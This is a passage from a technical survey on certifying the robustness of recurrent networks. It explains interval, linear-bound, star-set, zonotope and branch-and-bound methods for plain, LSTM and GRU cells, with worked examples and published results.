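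One option is to approximate the nonlinear functions. Hosseini and colleagues note that their formulation admits LSTMs and that piecewise linear functions can approximate nonlinear systems as closely as one likes, though they experimented only with ReLU networks. For one sigmoid, linear interpolation on [−8, 8] with 16 equal pieces is off by at most about 0.012. A sound encoding then has to allow a band of that width around the interpolation at every gate and every step, and the solver must choose among up to 16 pieces where a ReLU has two. A product depends on two variables, so it needs patches of a surface, and their number grows with the square of the resolution. The resulting encoding is sound but no longer complete, because a solution of the MILP may lie inside the band but off the curve.

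The other way is to replace the MILP with linear bounds on each operation. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) encloses the combinations σ(u) tanh(v) and σ(u)v between planes. Branch-and-bound can tighten such bounds by splitting the input range of a nonlinear operation and bounding each part separately. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) applied this idea to LSTMs with 32 hidden units and 4 or 7 input frames, and with 64 units and 4 frames. With one step per frame, the network with 32 units and 7 frames contains 224 copies of an LSTM unit, with 1,792 nonlinear operations in total. A sigmoid stays curved however often it is split, whereas a ReLU split once at zero is linear on both sides. No number of splits therefore reduces every subproblem to a linear program, and the search may never end if the worst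 output lies exactly on the threshold.

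## Bounding simple recurrent layers step by step

Exact encodings become slow after about ten steps, so most verifiers begin with a method that takes less computation. They enclose each nonlinear operation between simple bounds and carry these bounds through the unrolled network. This method is sound but not complete, and its usefulness depends mainly on how fast the bounds loosen from step to step.

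### Interval propagation

The simplest bounds are intervals, one for each hidden unit, which together form a box. Suppose h_{t-1} lies in a box with midpoint m and half-widths w (both vectors), and each coordinate of x_t lies within ε of a recorded value x̄_t. The input to the activation function is p_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b, and its coordinates lie in intervals with

midpoint W m + U x̄_t + b and half-width |W| w + ε |U| 1

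where |W| is the matrix of absolute values and 1 is a vector of ones. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are all increasing, so applying f to both ends of each interval gives a box for h_t. One step costs about as much as evaluating the cell twice.

On the accumulator and the leaky accumulator, this method is exact. With two or more units it can lose a great deal, because a box stores the range of each unit but not how the units vary together. Consider a state with two units that each step rotates by 45 degrees and scales by 0.9:

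h_t = ReLU(W h_{t-1} + b), with W ≈ [0.636 −0.636; 0.636 0.636] and b ≈ (10, −2.73)

The point (10, 10) maps to itself. Suppose the first input leaves each coordinate of the state anywhere within 0.05 of 10, and all later inputs are zero. Every ReLU stays active, so the network rotates the square of possible states about (10, 10) and shrinks it. After an even number of steps, the sides of the square are parallel to the axes again. Its half-width then compares with that of the propagated box as follows.

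| Further steps | True half-width | Half-width from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.131 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.344 |
| 12 | 0.014 | 0.904 |
| 16 | 0.0093 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 0.0061 | 6.22 |

After one step the true set is a square rotated by 45°. The smallest box around it includes four corner regions that no input can reach, and the next step rotates these too. Each step therefore multiplies the width of the box by 0.9(cos 45° + sin 45°) ≈ 1.27. Over 20 steps the box grows about 125-fold, while the true set shrinks to 0.12 of its original size. The ReLUs don't contribute to this growth, since even the last box, [3.8, 16.2] in each coordinate, contains only positive values.

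Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), which concerns differential equations, uses Moore's classical example of a square that rotates without shrinking. If we draw a new box around the rotated previous box after each 45-degree turn, the box is 16 times too wide after eight turns.

As long as all ReLUs are active, the half-widths follow the recursion w_t = |W| w_{t-1} + ε |U| 1. In general they stay bounded only if every eigenvalue of |W| is below 1 in absolute value, whereas the true spread depends on W. In the example, the largest eigenvalue has absolute value 0.9 for W and 1.27 for |W|, so the intervals diverge even though the influence of past inputs on the network fades (see the section on contraction). Intervals can grow much faster in wider layers. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues,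 2024) proves that a randomly chosen orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths, widens a box by a factor of about √(2n/π) for n units, or about 9 per step for 128 units.

### Linear bounds from the output back to the input

The remedy is to wait until the end to compute the box. For a chain of linear maps, *POLAR-Express* (2023), a method for neural controllers, multiplies the matrices first and evaluates an interval only once, which gives the tightest possible box. Activation functions prevent this, but each can be replaced with a linear relaxation. Ko and colleagues applied this approach to recurrent networks in 2019, building on CROWN, a method for feed-forward networks.

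Take a plain layer, two steps, and the score of label j, y_j = V_j h_2 + d_j, where V_j is a row of the output matrix and d_j a bias. Assume for now that the range [l, u] of every coordinate of p_1 and p_2 is known. For each hidden unit at each step, choose two lines that enclose f on that range:

α_L p + β_L ≤ f(p) ≤ α_U p + β_U for l ≤ p ≤ u

Let a_2 = V_j be the row of coefficients on h_2 = f(p_2). To bound y_j from above, use the upper line of a unit where its coefficient in a_2 is non-negative, and the lower line where it is negative. Collect the chosen slopes in λ_2 and the chosen intercepts in δ_2, and let q_2 = a_2 ⊙ λ_2. Then

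y_j ≤ q_2 p_2 + a_2 δ_2 + d_j

Replacing p_2 by its definition gives

y_j ≤ q_2 W h_1 + q_2 U x_2 + q_2 b + a_2 δ_2 + d_j

The right-hand side is linear in h_1, with coefficients a_1 = q_2 W. Since h_1 = f(p_1), the same move works again. The signs of a_1 select the lines for step 1, q_1 = a_1 ⊙ λ_1, and

y_j ≤ q_1 W h_0 + Σ_{t=1,2} (q_t U x_t + q_t b + a_t δ_t) + d_j

Only the inputs remain. Each x_t may be any vector x̄_t + e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε, and the largest value of q_t U e over this ball is ε‖q_t U‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. If ε limits each coordinate separately, the worst e has every coordinate at ±ε with matching signs, so the dual norm is the sum of absolute values. If ε limits the Euclidean length, the worst e points along q_t U, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. The final bound is

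y_j ≤ q_1 W h_0 + Σ_{t=1,2} (q_t U x̄_t + ε‖q_t U‖_* + q_t b + a_t δ_t) + d_j

For T steps, the sum runs to T and each a_{t-1} equals q_t W. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound on y_j.

We can check this bound on the leaky accumulator with inputs 2 and 1, each uncertain by 0.5. Both ReLUs are active, so q_2 = 1 and q_1 = 0.5, and the upper bound on h_2 is 0.5 · 2 + 1 + 0.5(0.5 + 1) = 2.75. The inputs 2.5 and 1.5 attain it.

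In the rotation example, too, both lines of every ReLU coincide with f(p) = p, so twenty backward steps only multiply by W twenty times. Twenty turns of 45 degrees make two and a half full turns, so W^20 is −0.12 times the identity. The resulting bound on each coordinate, ±0.0061 around 10, is the true range.

The ranges [l, u] come from the same procedure. For step 1, interval arithmetic is exact. For each later step, a backward pass runs from the rows of W to the first input, so the total work grows with the square of the horizon. The lines depend on the ranges and the ranges depend on ε, so there is no closed formula for the largest certified ε, and Ko and colleagues find it by binary search. To certify a change to a single word, they set ε to zero at all steps except that word's.

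A label j is certain if the lower bound on its score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. Bounding the difference y_j − y_i directly is often better, because anything that raises both scores then cancels. LeCates and Wu do this in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) by adding the output condition to the network as one more linear layer. Like comparable tools, Luna uses floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs hold only up to rounding errors.

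### Units whose input range crosses zero

In a ReLU network, linear bounds lose precision only at undecided units, whose input range [l, u] satisfies l < 0 < u. The best upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which lies −lu/(u − l) above the true value when the input is 0. This gap is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 1 for [−2, 2]. Tanh is curved everywhere, but on each side of zero it bends in only one direction, so an upper and a lower line can follow it closely. When the input range crosses zero, the bend reverses within the range and the lines have to be farther apart.

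For an undecided ReLU, any line αp with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, but the choice of α affects how tight later bounds are. With inputs in [−3, 3], the accumulator's first range is [−3, 3]. Giving the lower line the same slope as the chord, α = 0.5, yields h_1 ≥ −1.5 and therefore p_2 ≥ −4.5. Setting α = 0 yields the exact bound, p_2 ≥ −3, which intervals also find. Backward bounds with poorly chosen lines can therefore be looser than interval bounds. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, tunes every α by gradient descent. According to LeCates and Wu, it underlies the two best tools in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

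In a recurrent network, these losses compound across steps. A gap of size g at unit r and step t can loosen the final bound by as much as |a_{t,r}| g. Computing a_t involves one multiplication by W for each later step, which can shrink or enlarge the effect of early gaps. Loose bounds at one step also widen the ranges at the next, so more units have ranges that cross zero and each gap grows.

Ko and colleagues measured the combined effect in 2019, on plain networks that read images of handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. They compared the largest change per step that they could certify with the smallest change for which an attack succeeded. The true limit for each image lies between the two. The figures are averages for networks with 64 hidden units, and changes are measured by Euclidean length.

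| Steps | Certified | Successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.249 | 1.707 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.111 | 1.145 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 0.053 | 0.928 | 17.6 |

Longer sequences were easier to attack. The smallest perturbation that attacks found fell by 46 per cent, while the certified radius fell by 79 per cent. Part of the gap may be due to weak attacks, since the true limit is unknown, but the gap would also be expected to widen as relaxation errors accumulate.

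### Star sets

Another approach is to carry the dependencies between units forward. Krukowski and colleagues do this with affine arithmetic, which writes every quantity as a linear function of variables in [−1, 1]. Affine arithmetic is exact on linear layers, and each undecided ReLU adds one variable for the approximation error. The star sets of Tran and colleagues are more flexible because they can also impose linear constraints on the variables.

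To compute one exact step, the method multiplies the centre and basis vectors of the hidden-state star by W and those of the input star by U. It then adds the two centres and the bias, places the two sets of basis vectors side by side, and keeps the constraints of both stars. At an undecided ReLU, it splits the star into one part with the added constraint p ≥ 0 and another with p < 0, and sets that coordinate to zero in the second part. The star keeps the variables of all earlier inputs, so if part of a final star is unsafe, the constraints of that part describe exactly the input sequences that lead there. The method therefore returns all counterexamples rather than one.

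The approximate form never cuts. For each undecided ReLU it introduces a new variable y with three constraints,

y ≥ 0, y ≥ p, y ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l)

which describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. Backward bounds have to commit to a single lower line, whereas the star keeps both lower sides of the triangle. The price is that finding a range now takes two linear programs per unit. To save time, Tran and colleagues can solve them only for the units with the largest triangles and estimate the other ranges from the limits on the variables. (Their formula for the area, u(u − l)/2, should be −lu/2. The slip affects the order in which units get attention, not soundness.)

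They tested both forms in 2023 on the speaker-recognition networks of Jacoby and colleagues. The inputs were 25 random vectors, each repeated at every step, with changes of up to 0.01 and horizons from 2 to 20. The exact form ran on a small network with one recurrent layer. For some vectors, it needed only one star even at 20 steps and finished in about a hundredth of a second. For the worst vector, it needed 3 stars at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, where verification took 378 seconds. These counts are Fibonacci numbers five places apart, so the number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step. Despite this exponential growth, the exact method had a tenfold average lead over RNSVerify on the same 20-step queries.

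The main alternative to the approximate form was RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool of Jacoby and colleagues. The next table shows how many of the 25 vectors each method reported as robust at 20 steps, and the time in seconds. The two numbers in a network's name are the sizes of its recurrent layers, and "estimates only" means the ranges were computed without solving linear programs.

| Network | RnnVerify | Approximate stars | Stars, estimates only |
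|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 25 (5.0) | 23 (0.08) | 23 (0.05) |
| 2, 2 | 25 (8.3) | 9 (91.7) | 6 (0.28) |
| 4, 0 | 12 (150.8) | 25 (0.13) | 24 (0.05) |
| 4, 2 | 15 (14.1) | 18 (14.3) | 15 (0.33) |
| 4, 4 | 8 (2.6) | 21 (509.0) | 12 (0.43) |
| 8, 0 | 2 (14.4) | 17 (10.6) | 9 (0.07) |

Of the 2,850 queries across all networks and horizons, approximate stars proved 2,463, RnnVerify 2,191, and stars with estimates only 1,978. The speedup of 100 to 5,000 times reported in the paper's abstract holds for some networks, but on the one with two layers of four units, the approximate method took about 200 times as long as RnnVerify at 20 steps.

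The comparison has a more serious problem. On the small network, RnnVerify reported all 25 vectors as robust at every horizon, but the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. Tran and colleagues then raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, and RnnVerify still reported all 25 as robust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, so the error is more likely in RnnVerify or in how they set it up. In either case, some of its 2,191 proofs may be false, including those on the two networks where it seems to outperform the star methods.

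Later work has made the sets sparser to save time. Zhang and Xu replace the growing list of stars with a single hybrid zonotope and use CROWN to find which ReLUs are undecided, so their method combines the two approaches in this section.

### Splitting a few influential units

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits only some units, a middle course between one relaxation for everything and a full case analysis. It starts from the backward bounds of Ko and colleagues. If these fail to certify a sequence, the method picks a unit whose range [l, u] crosses zero and creates two subproblems, one with the range [0, u] and one with [l, 0]. It recomputes the bounds for all later steps in each subproblem and certifies the sequence only if both succeed. The split makes the relaxation of a ReLU exact and brings the lines bounding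 a tanh closer together.

Lin and Hong choose the unit to split using gradient-based SHAP scores, which estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the score of the correct label. They keep the five undecided units with the highest SHAP scores and split the earliest first, because a tighter range at an early step improves the ranges at all later steps. They allow up to 31 splits, the number needed for a full binary tree of five levels.

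The experiments cover plain networks with 16 to 128 units on two tasks: CIFAR10 photographs cut into 8 to 32 pieces, and handwritten digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen strokes. For each of the first 50 samples, Lin and Hong raised the permitted Euclidean change per step from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed. A sample counts as "recovered" if splitting certifies it at the radius where the plain bounds failed. The counts measure how often splitting extends a certificate by at least one increment, and an unrecovered sample keeps any certificate it had at a smaller radius. Each cell gives the number of recovered samples for ReLU networks, then for tanh networks.

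| Task and steps | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8 | 24 / 35 | 33 / 28 | 32 / 30 | 25 / 25 |
| Strokes, 30 | 20 / 30 | 24 / 19 | 10 / 9 | 4 / 3 |
| Strokes, 40 | 13 / 22 | 17 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 3 / 0 |
| Strokes, 45 | 5 / 16 | 11 / 9 | 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 |

All counts are out of 50, except for the two smaller ReLU networks at 8 steps, where they are out of 43 and 47 because the plain bounds failed for only that many samples. At 128 units and 40 strokes, splitting recovered 3 of 50 samples for ReLU and none for tanh. Comparing lengths within a task is safer because the first row comes from a different task. On strokes, the total over all four sizes fell from 58 at 30 steps to 25 at 45 for ReLU, and from 61 to 32 for tanh, with a dip to 26 at 40 steps. On CIFAR10 with 64 units, the count fell from 32 at 8 steps to 12 at 32 steps for ReLU, and from 30 to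 4 for tanh.

Splitting into a fixed number of subproblems helps less on longer sequences. An example is the small network from the previous section, where z_t is always 0 but the relaxation of the unit a adds 0.5 to the upper bound on z_t at every step. Splitting a at one step removes that step's 0.5 in both subproblems. Splitting it at k different steps gives a bound of (t − k)/2, which proves z_t ≤ 2 up to t = 4 + k and takes 2^k subproblems. Five levels of splitting extend the proof from 4 steps to 9, but reaching 40 steps would take 36 levels, or about 69 billion subproblems. Real networks have more units to split. With 128 units and 40 steps, five splits per branch cover at most 5 of the 5,120 unit-step pairs.

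Lin and Hong also tried LSTMs with 4 to 32 units on digit images. Here they chose each split point to minimise the area between the bounding lines, because zero has no special role for a gate. (Products of gates need bounding planes instead of lines, which the next section explains. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) tries to tighten these planes.) Over the four sizes, splitting recovered 70 of the 127 samples on which the plain bounds had failed at one step, 112 of 176 at two, 89 of 200 at four and 42 of 200 at seven. The recovery rate starts to fall much earlier than for plain networks, which Lin and Hong attribute to the additional gate relaxations at every step.

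The method is sound because the two subproblems together cover every value the unit can take. It is incomplete, partly because the number of splits is limited and partly because the published bound for each subproblem maximises over the whole input ball, including inputs that belong to the other subproblem. For example, −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is at most 0, but fixing both ReLUs for positive x turns it into −x, whose maximum over [−1, 1] is 1. Even with unlimited splits, the method would therefore leave some robust sequences unproven unless it also restricted the inputs in each branch.

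## Linear bounds for LSTM and GRU cells

The backward pass of the previous section works for any cell whose nonlinear operations lie between linear bounds. In a plain layer, each of these operations has one input, so two lines are enough to bound it. Gated cells also multiply quantities that vary with the network's input, and most of the difficulty in verifying them comes from bounding these products.

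### Why products need planes

An LSTM contains only two kinds of product. The output gate times the tanh of the memory cell, and the input gate times the new content, both have the form σ(x) tanh(y). The forget gate times the old memory has the form σ(x)y. In this section x and y stand for two numbers inside the cell, each with a known range. The graph of such a product is a surface, so the counterpart of a bounding line is a plane. A lower plane satisfies

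Ax + By + C ≤ σ(x) tanh(y) for l_x ≤ x ≤ u_x and l_y ≤ y ≤ u_y

and an upper plane satisfies the reverse inequality.

The surface of σ(x)y is a saddle at every point, bending upwards in one direction and downwards in another, because the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives, −(σ(x)(1 − σ(x)))², is negative everywhere. The surface of σ(x) tanh(y) is also a saddle near y = 0. Any tangent plane would be a valid lower bound for a convex surface and a valid upper bound for a concave one, but it cuts through a saddle. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that the best bounding planes have no closed formula.

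A GRU needs no further functions. The reset gate times the old state has the form σ(x)y, and the update gate times the candidate has the form σ(x) tanh(y). The third product, one minus the update gate times the old state, also has the form σ(x)y because 1 − σ(x) equals σ(−x). But bounding the last two products separately ignores that their weights add up to 1. If the old state and the candidate are both 1 and the update gate lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the new state is exactly 1, while intervals for the two products add up to [0.8, 1.2]. Writing the new state as h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ (g_t − h_{t-1}) avoids this loss and leaves a single product, again of the form σ(x)y.

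### The backward pass through an LSTM step

Ko and colleagues worked out the pass for LSTMs and GRUs in 2019. Suppose it arrives at step t with a coefficient a ≥ 0 on one coordinate of h_t = σ(p_o) tanh(c_t), where p_o is the input of the output gate's sigmoid. An upper plane gives

a h_t ≤ a(A p_o + B c_t + C)

The memory cell c_t now has the coefficient k = aB, plus anything that step t + 1 has already placed on it. Since c_t = σ(p_f) c_{t-1} + σ(p_i) tanh(p_g), two more planes apply, upper ones if k is positive and lower ones if it is negative:

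k c_t ≤ k(A′ p_f + B′ c_{t-1} + C′ + A″ p_i + B″ p_g + C″)

The four quantities p_o, p_f, p_i and p_g are linear in h_{t-1} and x_t, so substituting their expressions leaves coefficients on h_{t-1}, c_{t-1} and x_t. The pass then moves on to step t − 1. It carries two vectors of coefficients, one for the hidden state and one for the memory, whereas a plain layer needs only one.

A horizontal plane at the minimum or maximum of the product is always a valid bound, but Ko and colleagues use gradient descent to look for tilted planes. Each unit has three products per step, and each product needs two planes, so an LSTM with 32 units and seven steps needs 1,344 planes. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with 14.

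The 2019 results on images of handwritten digits allow a comparison with plain networks. All networks in the table have 32 units. Each entry gives the largest certified change, then the smallest successful attack, both measured as the average Euclidean change per step.

| Steps | Plain, certified | Plain, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.203 | 1.377 | 0.232 | 1.332 |
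| 7 | 0.105 | 1.030 | 0.140 | 1.073 |
| 14 | 0.049 | 0.758 | 0.059 | 0.909 |

The LSTMs have slightly larger certified changes than the plain networks at every length, so the gates did not weaken the certificates here. At four steps, the change found by the attack is between 6 and 7 times the certified change for the plain network and just under 6 times for the LSTM. At 14 steps, it is about 15 times the certified change for both.

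### How the forget gate carries error

At each step, the pass multiplies the coefficient on the memory by B′. For a tight plane, B′ is close to the forget gate's value, σ(p_f), because that is the slope of σ(p_f)c with respect to c. An error in the memory is therefore multiplied by roughly the product of the intervening forget gates by the time it reaches a later step.

In this example, one unit has c_{t-1} in [0.8, 1.2], and the gates are known exactly, with i_t = 0.5, g_t = 0.4 and o_t = 0.8. The table shows one step for two values of the forget gate, and how much of the original ±0.2 uncertainty remains over later steps if the forget gate keeps its value.

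| | f = 0.95 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| c_t | [0.96, 1.34] | [0.24, 0.26] |
| h_t | [0.595, 0.697] | [0.188, 0.203] |
| Half-width in the memory after 1 step | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| After 5 steps | 0.155 | 0.00000006 |
| After 20 steps | 0.072 | practically 0 |

If each step also adds an error of at most e, the total approaches e/(1 − f), which is 20e for f = 0.95 and 1.05e for f = 0.05.

In practice the forget gate is uncertain too. If f lies within φ of f_0 and the old memory lies within w of a positive value c_0, with φ no larger than f_0 and w no larger than c_0, the range of their product has half-width f_0 w + c_0 φ. In the example, a forget gate between 0.94 and 0.96 gives 0.95 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.2, so the gate's uncertainty cancels all the shrinkage. With a memory of 5 instead of 1, the same uncertainty would add 0.05 per step.

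The hidden state can conceal such errors for a while. A memory anywhere between 3 and 5 has a tanh between 0.995 and 1, and an output gate near 0 hides the memory completely. The range of h_t is then narrow although that of c_t is wide, and the error comes out when the gate opens or the memory shrinks. The forget gates near 1 that let an LSTM remember over long spans therefore also preserve approximation errors. (The section on contraction derives stability conditions for gated cells.)

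Certificates for changes to a single step fit this account. On an LSTM that reads a digit image in seven slices, *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* certified smaller changes to early slices than to late ones, and attributes this to errors that pass through all the later steps. Ko and colleagues saw the same trend on digits recorded as pen strokes, but they attribute it to the drawing itself, because an early point affects the position of everything after it. The size of a certified change can't show which explanation is right, because it is small both when the network is fragile and when the bounds are loose.

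### Zonotopes

Du and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, used zonotopes to certify recurrent networks. A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables e_1, e_2, … in [−1, 1], as in the affine arithmetic described earlier. Let a forget gate be 0.9 + 0.05e_1 and a memory 1 − 0.2e_1, so that the same input variation raises one and lowers the other. Their product is

0.9 − 0.13e_1 − 0.01e_1²

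The squared term is not linear, so a simple zonotope product replaces it with 0.01e_2, where e_2 is a new variable. This gives the range [0.76, 1.04], while the true range is [0.76, 1.02]. Plain interval arithmetic does not track that both factors depend on e_1, and gives [0.68, 1.14].

A zonotope encloses each product between two parallel planes, because the new variable only moves the value up or down by up to a fixed amount. The planes of Ko and colleagues can have different slopes and may lie closer to the surface. However, zonotopes move forward with the computation and keep the links between quantities without a separate backward pass for each range.

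### Fitting a plane and making it sound

Running gradient descent for every plane is slow and may not find the best one. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* replaced it in 2020 with a two-step procedure, implemented in a verifier called Prover. The first step samples points in the rectangle and solves a linear program for A, B and C. The program minimizes the sum of the gaps between the plane and the surface at the samples, while keeping the plane on or below the surface at each one. The second step finds the plane's greatest height above the surface anywhere in the rectangle and lowers the plane by that amount.

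The paper illustrates this with σ(x) tanh(y) on the rectangle [0.4, 1.6] × [−0.79, 0.62]. Prover uses 100 samples, but five are enough to show how it works. The linear program for the first five points in the table below yields, up to rounding, the plane

0.090x + 0.743y − 0.129

which touches the surface at the second, third and fourth points.

| Point (x, y) | σ(x) tanh(y) | Fitted plane | Shifted plane |
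|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.6), sample | −0.334 | −0.530 | −0.568 |
| (0.5, 0.5), sample | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.250 |
| (1.5, −0.6), sample | −0.439 | −0.440 | −0.478 |
| (1.5, 0.5), sample | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.340 |
| (1.2, 0.2), sample | 0.152 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| (1.6, −0.34) | −0.272 | −0.238 | −0.276 |
| (0.4, 0.62) | 0.330 | 0.368 | 0.330 |

The fitted plane satisfies every constraint of the linear program but is still unsound, because the program constrains it only at the samples. At the corner (0.4, 0.62), the plane is 0.038 too high. A verifier that used it could wrongly certify that a score never falls below some value.

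More samples make such violations smaller but can't exclude them. Prover therefore computes the largest violation exactly, using the fact that the difference between surface and plane can be smallest only at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both derivatives are zero. On the edge x = 1.6, for example, the derivative vanishes where σ(1.6)(1 − tanh² y) = 0.743. One solution is y ≈ −0.34, where the plane is 0.035 too high. For interior points, writing s for σ(x) and eliminating tanh(y) leaves a polynomial of degree four,

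s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − Bs − A² = 0

whose roots have a formula. Here no interior point qualifies, so the corner (0.4, 0.62) is the worst point and the constant drops from −0.129 to −0.167. For σ(x)y the search is shorter, since a saddle has no interior minimum. Averaged over the rectangle, the shifted plane lies 0.09 below the surface. A horizontal plane at the minimum, −0.548, lies 0.49 below it.

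The paper's plane, 0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01, is not a lower bound on the printed rectangle. At (1.6, −0.79) the plane gives −0.289, while the product is −0.548, so the constant would have to fall by 0.258. The weights in the example give y a range of 0.23 to 0.77, where the plane is a valid lower bound, so the error is probably in the printed interval rather than the method.

### Choosing the plane for the property

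The plane closest to the surface doesn't always give the best final bound, so Prover computes five lower and five upper planes for each product. One plane of each kind comes from samples of the whole rectangle. Each diagonal splits the rectangle into two triangles, and the other four planes come from samples of these triangles. Prover then shifts every plane until it is valid on the whole rectangle. Any weighted average of valid lower planes, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, is also a valid lower plane. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weights to raise the final bound, and it can stop at any moment without losing soundness. In the paper's example of a single cell with two labels, this raises the lower bound on the difference between the scores from −0.11 to 0.01, which proves the label. The true minimum is about 0.10.

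In the 2020 experiments on digit images, an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01. The table shows the share of the first 100 correctly classified images that Prover certified with a single plane and with tuned mixtures.

| Steps | Layers | Units per layer | Single plane | Tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% |
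| 4 | 1 | 64 | 92% | 93% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% |

Tuning made up for the loss from extra layers but not from extra steps. Going from four steps to seven reduced the certified share by 33 percentage points with a single plane and by 28 with tuning. Tuning also helped more as the perturbation grew. On the two-layer network with a perturbation limit of 0.013, the single plane certified 39 per cent and the mixture 89 per cent.

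Prover was also faster than POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues. For changes to the first of seven slices, Prover took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with tuning, while POPQORN took 2,160, and Prover certified larger changes. The comparison covers only ten images because POPQORN was too slow for more.

The paper's main application was speech. One LSTM, with two layers of 32 units, classified spoken digits in about 15 steps per recording. With single planes, Prover certified 86 per cent of the recordings at −90 decibels and 70 per cent at −80, where no sample of the waveform may change by more than a ten-thousandth of the recording's peak. At −70, tuning doubled the certified share. Before the LSTM receives the sound, preprocessing squares it and takes logarithms, and these operations also need bounds. When Prover used intervals for them instead of linear bounds, the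 certified share at −80 decibels fell from 70 to 20 per cent. A second network, with two layers of 50 units, classified 35 spoken words and was harder to certify. Even with tuning, Prover certified 75 per cent at −110 decibels and 46 per cent at −100. These were the first certificates for speech classifiers of this kind, but they cover only extremely quiet disturbances.

### Synthesising bounds for any gate

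Prover's exact shift depends on formulas for two particular products, so someone has to derive new ones for any other gate function. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) automates this. It also fits a plane to samples by linear programming, then estimates the largest violation with a fast local search. Because the search may miss the worst point, LinSyn adds a small safety margin and uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, to check whether any violation remains. The solver divides the rectangle into ever smaller boxes and uses interval arithmetic to rule out violations in each. If it can't rule them all out, LinSyn shifts the plane by another millionth and checks again. Computing a pair of bounds typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

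The benefit is greatest when both factors depend on the same variable, as in the activation function swish(x) = xσ(x). AutoLiRPA, a general bound-propagation tool, bounds σ(x) first and then the product, which partly loses the connection between the factors. For x in [−1.5, 5.5], its lower line is −0.15x − 0.495, which is −1.32 at the right end, where swish is about 5.48. LinSyn treats swish as one function and finds a much closer line.

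The two factors in an ordinary LSTM product are separate variables, so there is little to gain. In the 2022 experiments, LSTMs with 64 units classified sentences from film reviews as positive or not, and only the first word's vector could change, by up to 0.04 in each coordinate. On the standard LSTM, LinSyn certified 91 per cent of the sentences in 1,074 seconds and AutoLiRPA 93 per cent in 37. POPQORN also certified 93 per cent, in 1,517 seconds, although Paulsen and Wang describe LinSyn as equal or better. On an LSTM whose gates used a double exponential instead of the sigmoid, LinSyn certified 82 per cent and AutoLiRPA 16.

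### Reading text from photographs

Certified shares above 90 per cent on short sequences are weak evidence of how well the bounds work on larger systems. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) used Prover's bounds for networks that read words in photographs. Two of its three designs contain LSTMs. One has a single LSTM layer and merges repeated letters afterwards; the other adds a second LSTM that produces the letters one by one. The third is a transformer, which predicts all letters in parallel. The table gives the share of images certified at three limits on the change per pixel. Each share was calculated on the first 200 correctly read images in each dataset, then averaged over six datasets.

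| Design | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM layer | 97% | 73% | 40% | 49 |
| Two LSTM layers | 91% | 60% | 29% | 92 |
| Transformer | 97% | 71% | 55% | 14 |

The single-layer LSTM kept up with the transformer until the largest perturbation. Word length mattered more, as the certified share of both LSTM designs fell sharply for words of more than nine letters, and the two-layer LSTM did poorly from 11 letters on. Shao and colleagues also observed that the number of letters they could not rule out at a given position rose from step to step, usually steeply. The transformer lost less on long words because a longer word does not deepen its computation. The three designs also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of recurrence alone, but the dependence on word length fits the build-up of error described above.

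### Splitting inside the gates

When planes are too loose, branch-and-bound can tighten them. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* applied one such method, GenBaB, to LSTMs. GenBaB treats the network as a graph of operations and splits the range of a quantity that feeds one or more operations, rather than splitting an operation itself. The memory c_t feeds both tanh(c_t) and the next product f_{t+1} ⊙ c_t, so splitting its range once tightens the bounds on both.

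It also has to decide where to split. A curved function has no natural split point like a ReLU's zero, and the midpoint of the range is often a poor choice. For a function of one variable on [l, u], GenBaB looks for the point p that minimises

∫ from l to p of (U_1 − L_1) + ∫ from p to u of (U_2 − L_2)

where U_1 and L_1 are the upper and lower lines on the left part, and U_2 and L_2 those on the right. If a quantity feeds several operations, it adds up their gaps. It computes good split points once per network for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table, so that the search only has to look them up. To choose which quantity to split, it estimates the improvement from linear bounds it has already computed, which avoids a full new pass for every candidate.

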